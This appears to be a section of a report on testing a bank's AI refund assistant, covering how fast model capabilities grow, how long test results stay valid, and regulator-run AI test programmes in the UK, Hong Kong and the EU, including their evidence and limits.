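METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks they can complete. A model's time horizon is how long a task would take a skilled person if the model succeeds at it half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports that time horizons on its largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The growth over a test programme is then:

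growth = 2^(months ÷ 3.6)

By the time the bank finishes a 12-month testing programme, the newest models may complete software tasks about ten times as long as those available at the start could (3.33 doublings). Over a six-month programme, the increase would be roughly threefold.

This doesn't mean the refund assistant will become ten times as accurate, or that its test results will lose nine tenths of their value. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than real work and notes that AI agents do worse on messier ones. A bank also needs far more than success half the time, and METR says measuring the horizon at 99% success would require many more tasks. The research group Epoch AI found recent acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. It cautions that progress may not have sped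 up as much where correctness is harder to verify. Software can't easily check, for example, whether an explanation would mislead an anxious customer.

A refund conversation takes an employee about six minutes, so its length probably isn't what limits the assistant. The ability to complete longer tasks matters more if the bank plans to let the assistant work through a whole year of transactions or handle a complaint over several days. In those cases, a newer model might be able to do work that was impossible when the bank wrote its tests.

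Retirement dates are a more direct reason for the bank to plan for change. If it chooses a model that is four months old and tests for a year, the model will be 16 months old when the assistant reaches all customers, and the supplier may be about to withdraw it. The bank can put off this problem by building the sandbox and test set with any convenient model and choosing the final one just before the pilot. It should still budget for at least one full retest, including time for complaints specialists to grade it.

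Some test results stay valid longer than others. The permission checks stay valid until the tools or permission rules change. Accuracy figures for a pinned version can stay valid as long as customers keep asking similar questions, and the bank can check this by grading a fresh random sample every few months. Red-team results probably go out of date fastest, because attackers can use the newest models even when the bank can't. The bank should repeat the red-team exercise at least every six months, even if nothing in the assistant has changed.

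## Test programmes run by regulators and what they feed into

A bank can also apply to test the refund assistant in a regulator's programme. Some of these programmes give firms computing power, data or expert advice. Others clarify or relax the rules that apply to a test. A bank should find out which kind it is applying for, because the first kind does not protect it if the assistant breaks a rule.

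### What each side gets

Facilities matter most to small firms. A start-up may have a good idea for detecting fraud but lack the bank records to test it and the money for specialised processors. A large bank has both and is more likely to want to know how a rule written for human advisers applies to a language model.

Testing gives regulators an early look at systems they will later have to supervise. Ed Towers, who runs a data science unit at the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, explains in *AI Live Testing* (2026) that firms tell the regulator where they struggle to interpret its rules. Towers also hopes the testing will show how to turn broad principles into safe outcomes for customers.

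Firms often call the legal benefit "regulatory comfort", a phrase the FCA used in its April 2025 proposal for live testing. It can mean an official's informal opinion, which may reassure a manager but has little legal weight. Written individual guidance is stronger, because if a firm follows it in the circumstances it covers, the FCA treats the firm as having complied with the rule in question. A waiver or modification changes the FCA's own rule for that firm. None of these stops a customer from suing, and the FCA can't waive laws that Parliament made, such as data protection law.

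| Programme | What firms get | Real customers | Effect on the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supercharged Sandbox (UK) | Computing power, synthetic data, AI tools and mentors | No | None |
| AI Live Testing (UK) | Technical and regulatory advice | Yes | Possible guidance or waivers for individual firms |
| GenA.I. Sandbox and Sandbox++ (Hong Kong) | A shared computing platform and contact with supervisors | Mostly technical trials | Advice on existing rules |
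| AI regulatory sandboxes (EU) | A supervised test plan and an exit report | Sometimes | Protection from some fines |
| Real-world testing outside a sandbox (EU) | Permission to test certain high-risk systems before release | Yes | A temporary exemption with conditions |

### The UK's two programmes

The FCA's Supercharged Sandbox is for firms that are still experimenting. The *Supercharged Sandbox* page describes a secure cloud environment with specialised processors, development tools and synthetic financial data. The first group used it from September 2025 to January 2026, and the second has access from 13 July to 31 December 2026. The FCA says taking part doesn't mean it has approved, endorsed or authorised a product.

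The FCA accepted only 22 of 132 applicants (17%) for the first group and 21 of 199 (11%) for the second. It asks whether a proposal is genuinely innovative and whether the applicant needs the sandbox. The refund assistant would probably meet neither criterion, since many banks have chatbots and this bank already has a dummy ledger.

AI Live Testing is for firms that are nearly ready to launch. The FCA's *AI Live Testing Revised Terms of Reference* asks for a mature proof of concept, some completed tests and plans to deploy within the next few months. Towers says the programme should help firms escape "POC paralysis", in which they run one proof of concept after another without launching anything. Like Singapore's assurance programmes, AI Live Testing examines the whole application in its setting, not just the underlying model.

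Each project goes through three phases. In discovery, the firm discusses the application's purpose, design, governance and security with the FCA and its technical partner, the London company Advai, and the three agree on the application's main risks. In framework validation, they judge whether the firm's planned tests, safeguards and monitoring address those risks. In the third phase, the firm runs the application with real customers and monitors it against the agreed measures, and all three evaluate the results together.

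The second phase would probably help the refund assistant most. An outsider might notice, for example, that the bank planned to read only 5% of conversations and so would miss most costly errors. The third phase could also produce a useful amount of evidence. The FCA expects each group to test for about six months, so at 5,000 conversations a month the bank would collect 30,000. That would be just enough to show that the assistant meets limit B if reviewers read them all and found no costly wrong advice.

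The FCA may consider individual guidance, waivers or modified requirements for participants. It doesn't audit or certify their systems, and it can end a firm's participation at any time. Participation covers one use, and the firm has to discuss any material change to that use with the FCA. If, halfway through, the bank gave the refund assistant the power to change phone numbers, it couldn't assume the earlier agreement still applied.

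The first seven participants included NatWest, Monzo and Santander. Their applications covered uses such as debt resolution, financial advice and complaints, according to the FCA. Eight more projects from firms including Barclays, Experian and UBS followed in April 2026. Their uses included money-laundering checks and payments made by agents. The FCA (2026) expects testing to finish by the end of the year and plans to publish its evaluation in the first quarter of 2027.

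### What the UK has published so far

On 19 October 2026, without waiting for that evaluation, the FCA published examples of good practice and areas for improvement to advise other firms. *AI in financial services* (2026) draws these from the FCA's supervisory work and contact with industry as well as from the two test programmes. The supervisory work matters because it can include firms that would never volunteer for a test.

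The paper was partly a response to Parliament. The House of Commons Treasury Committee had recommended that the FCA publish practical guidance by the end of 2026, because firms found it hard to apply existing rules to AI. The law firm Latham & Watkins, whose summary appears in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), identifies three main subjects:

- the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and the treatment of vulnerable customers
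- governance and accountability
- operational resilience, a firm's ability to keep important services running when something fails

The paper explains how to apply existing rules and doesn't create separate rules for AI. Latham & Watkins still expects closer supervision, and advises firms to compare each of their AI uses with the examples and keep evidence of how they meet the FCA's expectations.

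The paper found weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring, with governance lagging behind deployment, according to a media alert reproduced in *Data Quality for AI Governance* (Wraight, 2026). A firm with these problems could run an excellent pilot and still fail to notice if its application got worse six months later. For the refund assistant, the bank would need to show who reads the graded samples of live answers, how often, and what happens when the error rate exceeds a limit.

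O'Hanlon (2026) reports in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* that the paper also warns of "overreliance" on these companies. The warning is directly relevant to model changes. In 2025, firms told the FCA that suppliers continuously updated large models without users being able to see the changes, and that some suppliers couldn't or wouldn't disclose known biases and margins of error. A bank can't force a supplier to explain its model, so the bank has to rely on its own retests.

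Lawyers disagree about how much the paper helps. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, thinks it does little to clarify what the regulator expects, and he is particularly concerned about the accountability of senior managers (Rundle, 2026, *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*). Examples of good practice can leave a manager unsure whether a slightly different approach would be acceptable. But more precise rules might fit the refund assistant and make no sense for a fraud detector, and they would need frequent revision. The FOW (2026) account of the FCA's plans suggests that the regulator chose examples partly to preserve its principles-based approach.

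Enforcement may settle some of the uncertainty. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* quotes lawyers who expect action over failings that the FCA found at more than 200 companies. A failure rate can't be calculated without knowing how many companies the FCA examined, but the number with failings is far larger than the 15 projects in AI Live Testing. Most firms will therefore learn the FCA's views on AI through supervision and published papers, not through a test programme.

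The Mills Review of AI in retail finance, which the FCA commissioned, made seven recommendations in July 2026. A&O Shearman (2026) reported that the FCA would review within three to six months which activities it regulates, and expected the regulator to clarify how its rules for senior managers and consumer protection apply to autonomous AI. On 24 November the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. A bank that lets an AI assistant pay refunds should check its design against that document even if it never joins a test programme.

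### Hong Kong after the first cohort

On 31 October 2025, the day Hong Kong's first sandbox cohort ended, the HKMA's head of banking supervision sent the resulting report to the chief executive of every bank it authorises. In the covering letter, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Sandbox*, Chu (2025) encouraged them to review the report and use its lessons on preparing data, evaluating output and monitoring. The letter imposed no new duty, but a bank that ignores its supervisor's practical advice may have to explain why after an avoidable failure.

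The HKMA had already picked its second cohort two weeks earlier. It selected 27 uses, involving 20 banks, from more than 60 proposals (HKMA, 2025). Applicants therefore wrote their proposals before they could read the full lessons of the first cohort, though those selected could still use the lessons in their trials, which began in early 2026. The regulator also added workshops where banks could meet technology companies and turn a problem into a workable trial. According to the Digital Policy Office's *Accelerating A.I. Innovation*, one workshop dealt with deepfakes, which are AI-generated imitations of real people's faces or voices.

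Several banks in the second cohort planned to use AI to attack their own defences against such fraud. Others planned to have one AI system check the quality of another's output, as an LLM judge does. The HKMA calls this approach "A.I. vs. A.I."

Sandbox++ expands the work by bringing in the regulators for securities, insurance and pensions alongside the HKMA. In August 2026 the four regulators chose 36 uses from nearly 100 proposals. The HKMA says the trials of these uses will focus on agents for tasks such as payments and insurance claims, and will examine how one AI system can oversee another's actions as they happen. The technical trials were due to start later in 2026.

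Checking actions is harder than grading finished answers because the checker has to decide before the refund is paid. Suppose the refund assistant makes 20,000 refund requests a month, of which 40 are improper. A checker that catches 90% of improper requests and wrongly stops 1% of proper ones would prevent 36 improper refunds but delay about 200 proper ones. Staff reviewing the stopped requests would find that only about one in seven was improper.

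The checker's value also depends on which requests it misses. The four refunds it lets through may all come from the same successful attack. Banks in the Hong Kong trials could make their results much more useful by publishing the share of planted errors the checker caught and the share of proper actions it stopped. If they report only that AI oversight improved quality, other banks will be unable to judge whether to copy it.

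### The EU's sandboxes

Article 57 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires each member state to have at least one AI sandbox, alone or jointly with other states. In a sandbox, a company agrees a plan with the authority and can develop, train and test its AI system for a limited time before release. The plan may include tests with real people.

The main legal benefit is protection from fines. If a company keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, the authorities cannot fine it for breaking the AI Act in the sandbox. The protection extends to other laws, such as data protection law, only if the authorities responsible for them helped supervise the test and gave guidance. The company remains liable for damage to other people. For example, a bank whose assistant wrongly told customers to delay their loan payments would still have to compensate them.

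At the end of the programme, the company can ask for written proof of what it successfully did, and the authority writes an exit report on the activities, results and lessons. Authorities and assessment bodies must take these documents "positively into account" when they later check the system, and should speed up those checks to a reasonable extent. The exit report isn't a certificate, and it covers only the version the company tested.

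Article 59 lets companies in a sandbox reuse personal data collected for another purpose, but only to develop systems that serve a substantial public interest in areas such as health, energy or public services. Even then, the data must be necessary, and its use in the sandbox must not lead to decisions about the people concerned. A bank in a sandbox therefore might not be allowed to test the refund assistant on old customer conversations.

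Companies can also test certain high-risk systems on real people outside a sandbox, under Articles 60 and 61. A system that assesses people's creditworthiness is on the high-risk list, whereas an assistant that only answers questions and refunds fees probably isn't. The main conditions are:

- the authority has approved a test plan, though silence for 30 days counts as approval unless national law says otherwise
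- the test lasts no more than six months, with one possible extension of up to six more
- participants generally give informed consent, and can withdraw at any time without giving a reason
- qualified people oversee the test
- people can effectively reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions

The last condition is stricter than it may look. Even if a bank reconsiders a loan application that the system wrongly rejected, the customer may already have lost the house they wanted to buy. Shadow running would avoid this harm.

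The Act originally required national sandboxes to be operating by 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments that included changing the Act's timetable and adding an EU-level sandbox from 2028. A company should therefore check the amended text and ask its national authority whether it is accepting applications. Spain started well before the deadline, but still took about 17 months to choose its first participants. It issued a decree setting the rules for a trial sandbox in November 2023 and selected 12 high-risk systems in April 2025.

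### Whether these programmes work

The best evidence comes from older sandboxes for financial technology, and most of it concerns business success. In a 2020 working paper for the Bank for International Settlements, Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues studied firms that entered the FCA's original regulatory sandbox. Because firms joined in successive groups, they could separate the effect of entry from general trends. Entrants raised about 15% more capital afterwards than firms that hadn't entered, and their chance of raising any rose by about half. The researchers attribute this partly to investors knowing more about the firms.

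This is good evidence that a sandbox can help a young company, but much weaker evidence that the company's customers are safer, since investors may value a regulator's attention even if the product hasn't improved. The finding also may not apply to Barclays or NatWest, which don't need a sandbox to raise money. To find out whether AI Live Testing reduces harm, the FCA would have to compare participants' error and complaint rates with those of similar applications outside the programme.

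Selection makes that comparison difficult. Hong Kong's regulators favour innovation and technical complexity, and AI Live Testing accepts only firms that have already done some testing, so applications that perform well might have done so without the programme. The pension and insurance company Scottish Widows took part in both groups of AI Live Testing and in the second Supercharged Sandbox, so there are fewer separate organisations than places. The sample is also so small that even if all 15 live projects finished without harming anyone, up to about 18% of similar projects could still cause harm, at 95% confidence.

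The regulators could reply that they want to develop test methods, not estimate an average. That is reasonable as long as nobody cites the results as evidence that AI in finance is generally safe. The FCA also tries to include small and large firms and a broad range of uses, so its methods should apply more widely.

Unpublished failures are a more serious problem. In the EU, an exit report becomes public only if both the company and the authority agree, and companies have little reason to publish a bad one. The FCA says it will seek approval before sharing confidential information. Hong Kong's first report and Singapore's case studies also contain few or no failure rates. Even accurate reports can easily give too favourable an impression. In 2017, for example, the FCA reported that about 90% of the firms that completed testing in its first regulatory sandbox group were heading for a wider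 launch. That was about 16 of the 18 firms that tested, or two thirds of the 24 accepted.

Confidentiality has a purpose, because firms would bring only their safest projects or hide their mistakes if the FCA named every firm whose chatbot gave bad advice. Removing names may not be enough to hide a firm's identity when only one firm in a group of eight is testing a particular kind of product. But regulators could still publish how many projects started, changed course and stopped, along with the types of failure across all groups. The FCA's 2027 evaluation would be far more useful with this information than with 15 success stories.

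Critics may also worry that regulators get too close to the firms they test with. Officials who have spent six months helping a bank design its safeguards may find it awkward to criticise them later. Advai, the FCA's technical partner, has a similar conflict. In its contract notice, the FCA (2025) asked the partner both to support work with firms and to contribute to publications about live testing, so Advai may end up describing the value of its own work. Participants in the second Supercharged Sandbox also get access to Claude through a collaboration between Anthropic and the FCA. This makes them more likely to build on Claude, even though the FCA warns firms about relying too much on AI providers.

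Keeping a distance also has drawbacks. An official who has never watched an agent mishandle a payment may write rules that are impossible to follow or easy to evade. Small firms might not be able to afford advanced models without a supplier's help. The UK and Hong Kong differ on how much separation is desirable. In 2025 respondents told the FCA that live testing should be separate from its supervision of firms, presumably so that they could discuss problems frankly. The FCA's terms of reference promise confidentiality but not that separation. In Hong Kong, the head of the securities regulator presents early, direct contact with supervisors as a benefit of Sandbox++. A sensible compromise would be to let supervisors attend but have people who didn't work on the programme evaluate it.

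Finally, reports can arrive too late to be useful. In September 2025 the FCA promised an evaluation after about 12 months. It later moved the date to the end of 2026, and then to early 2027. By then, at least 15 months will have passed since the first group of firms joined, and suppliers may have withdrawn some of the models those firms tested. Some delay is unavoidable because live tests take months. Regulators can partly make up for it by publishing lessons as they learn them, as the FCA did in October 2026.
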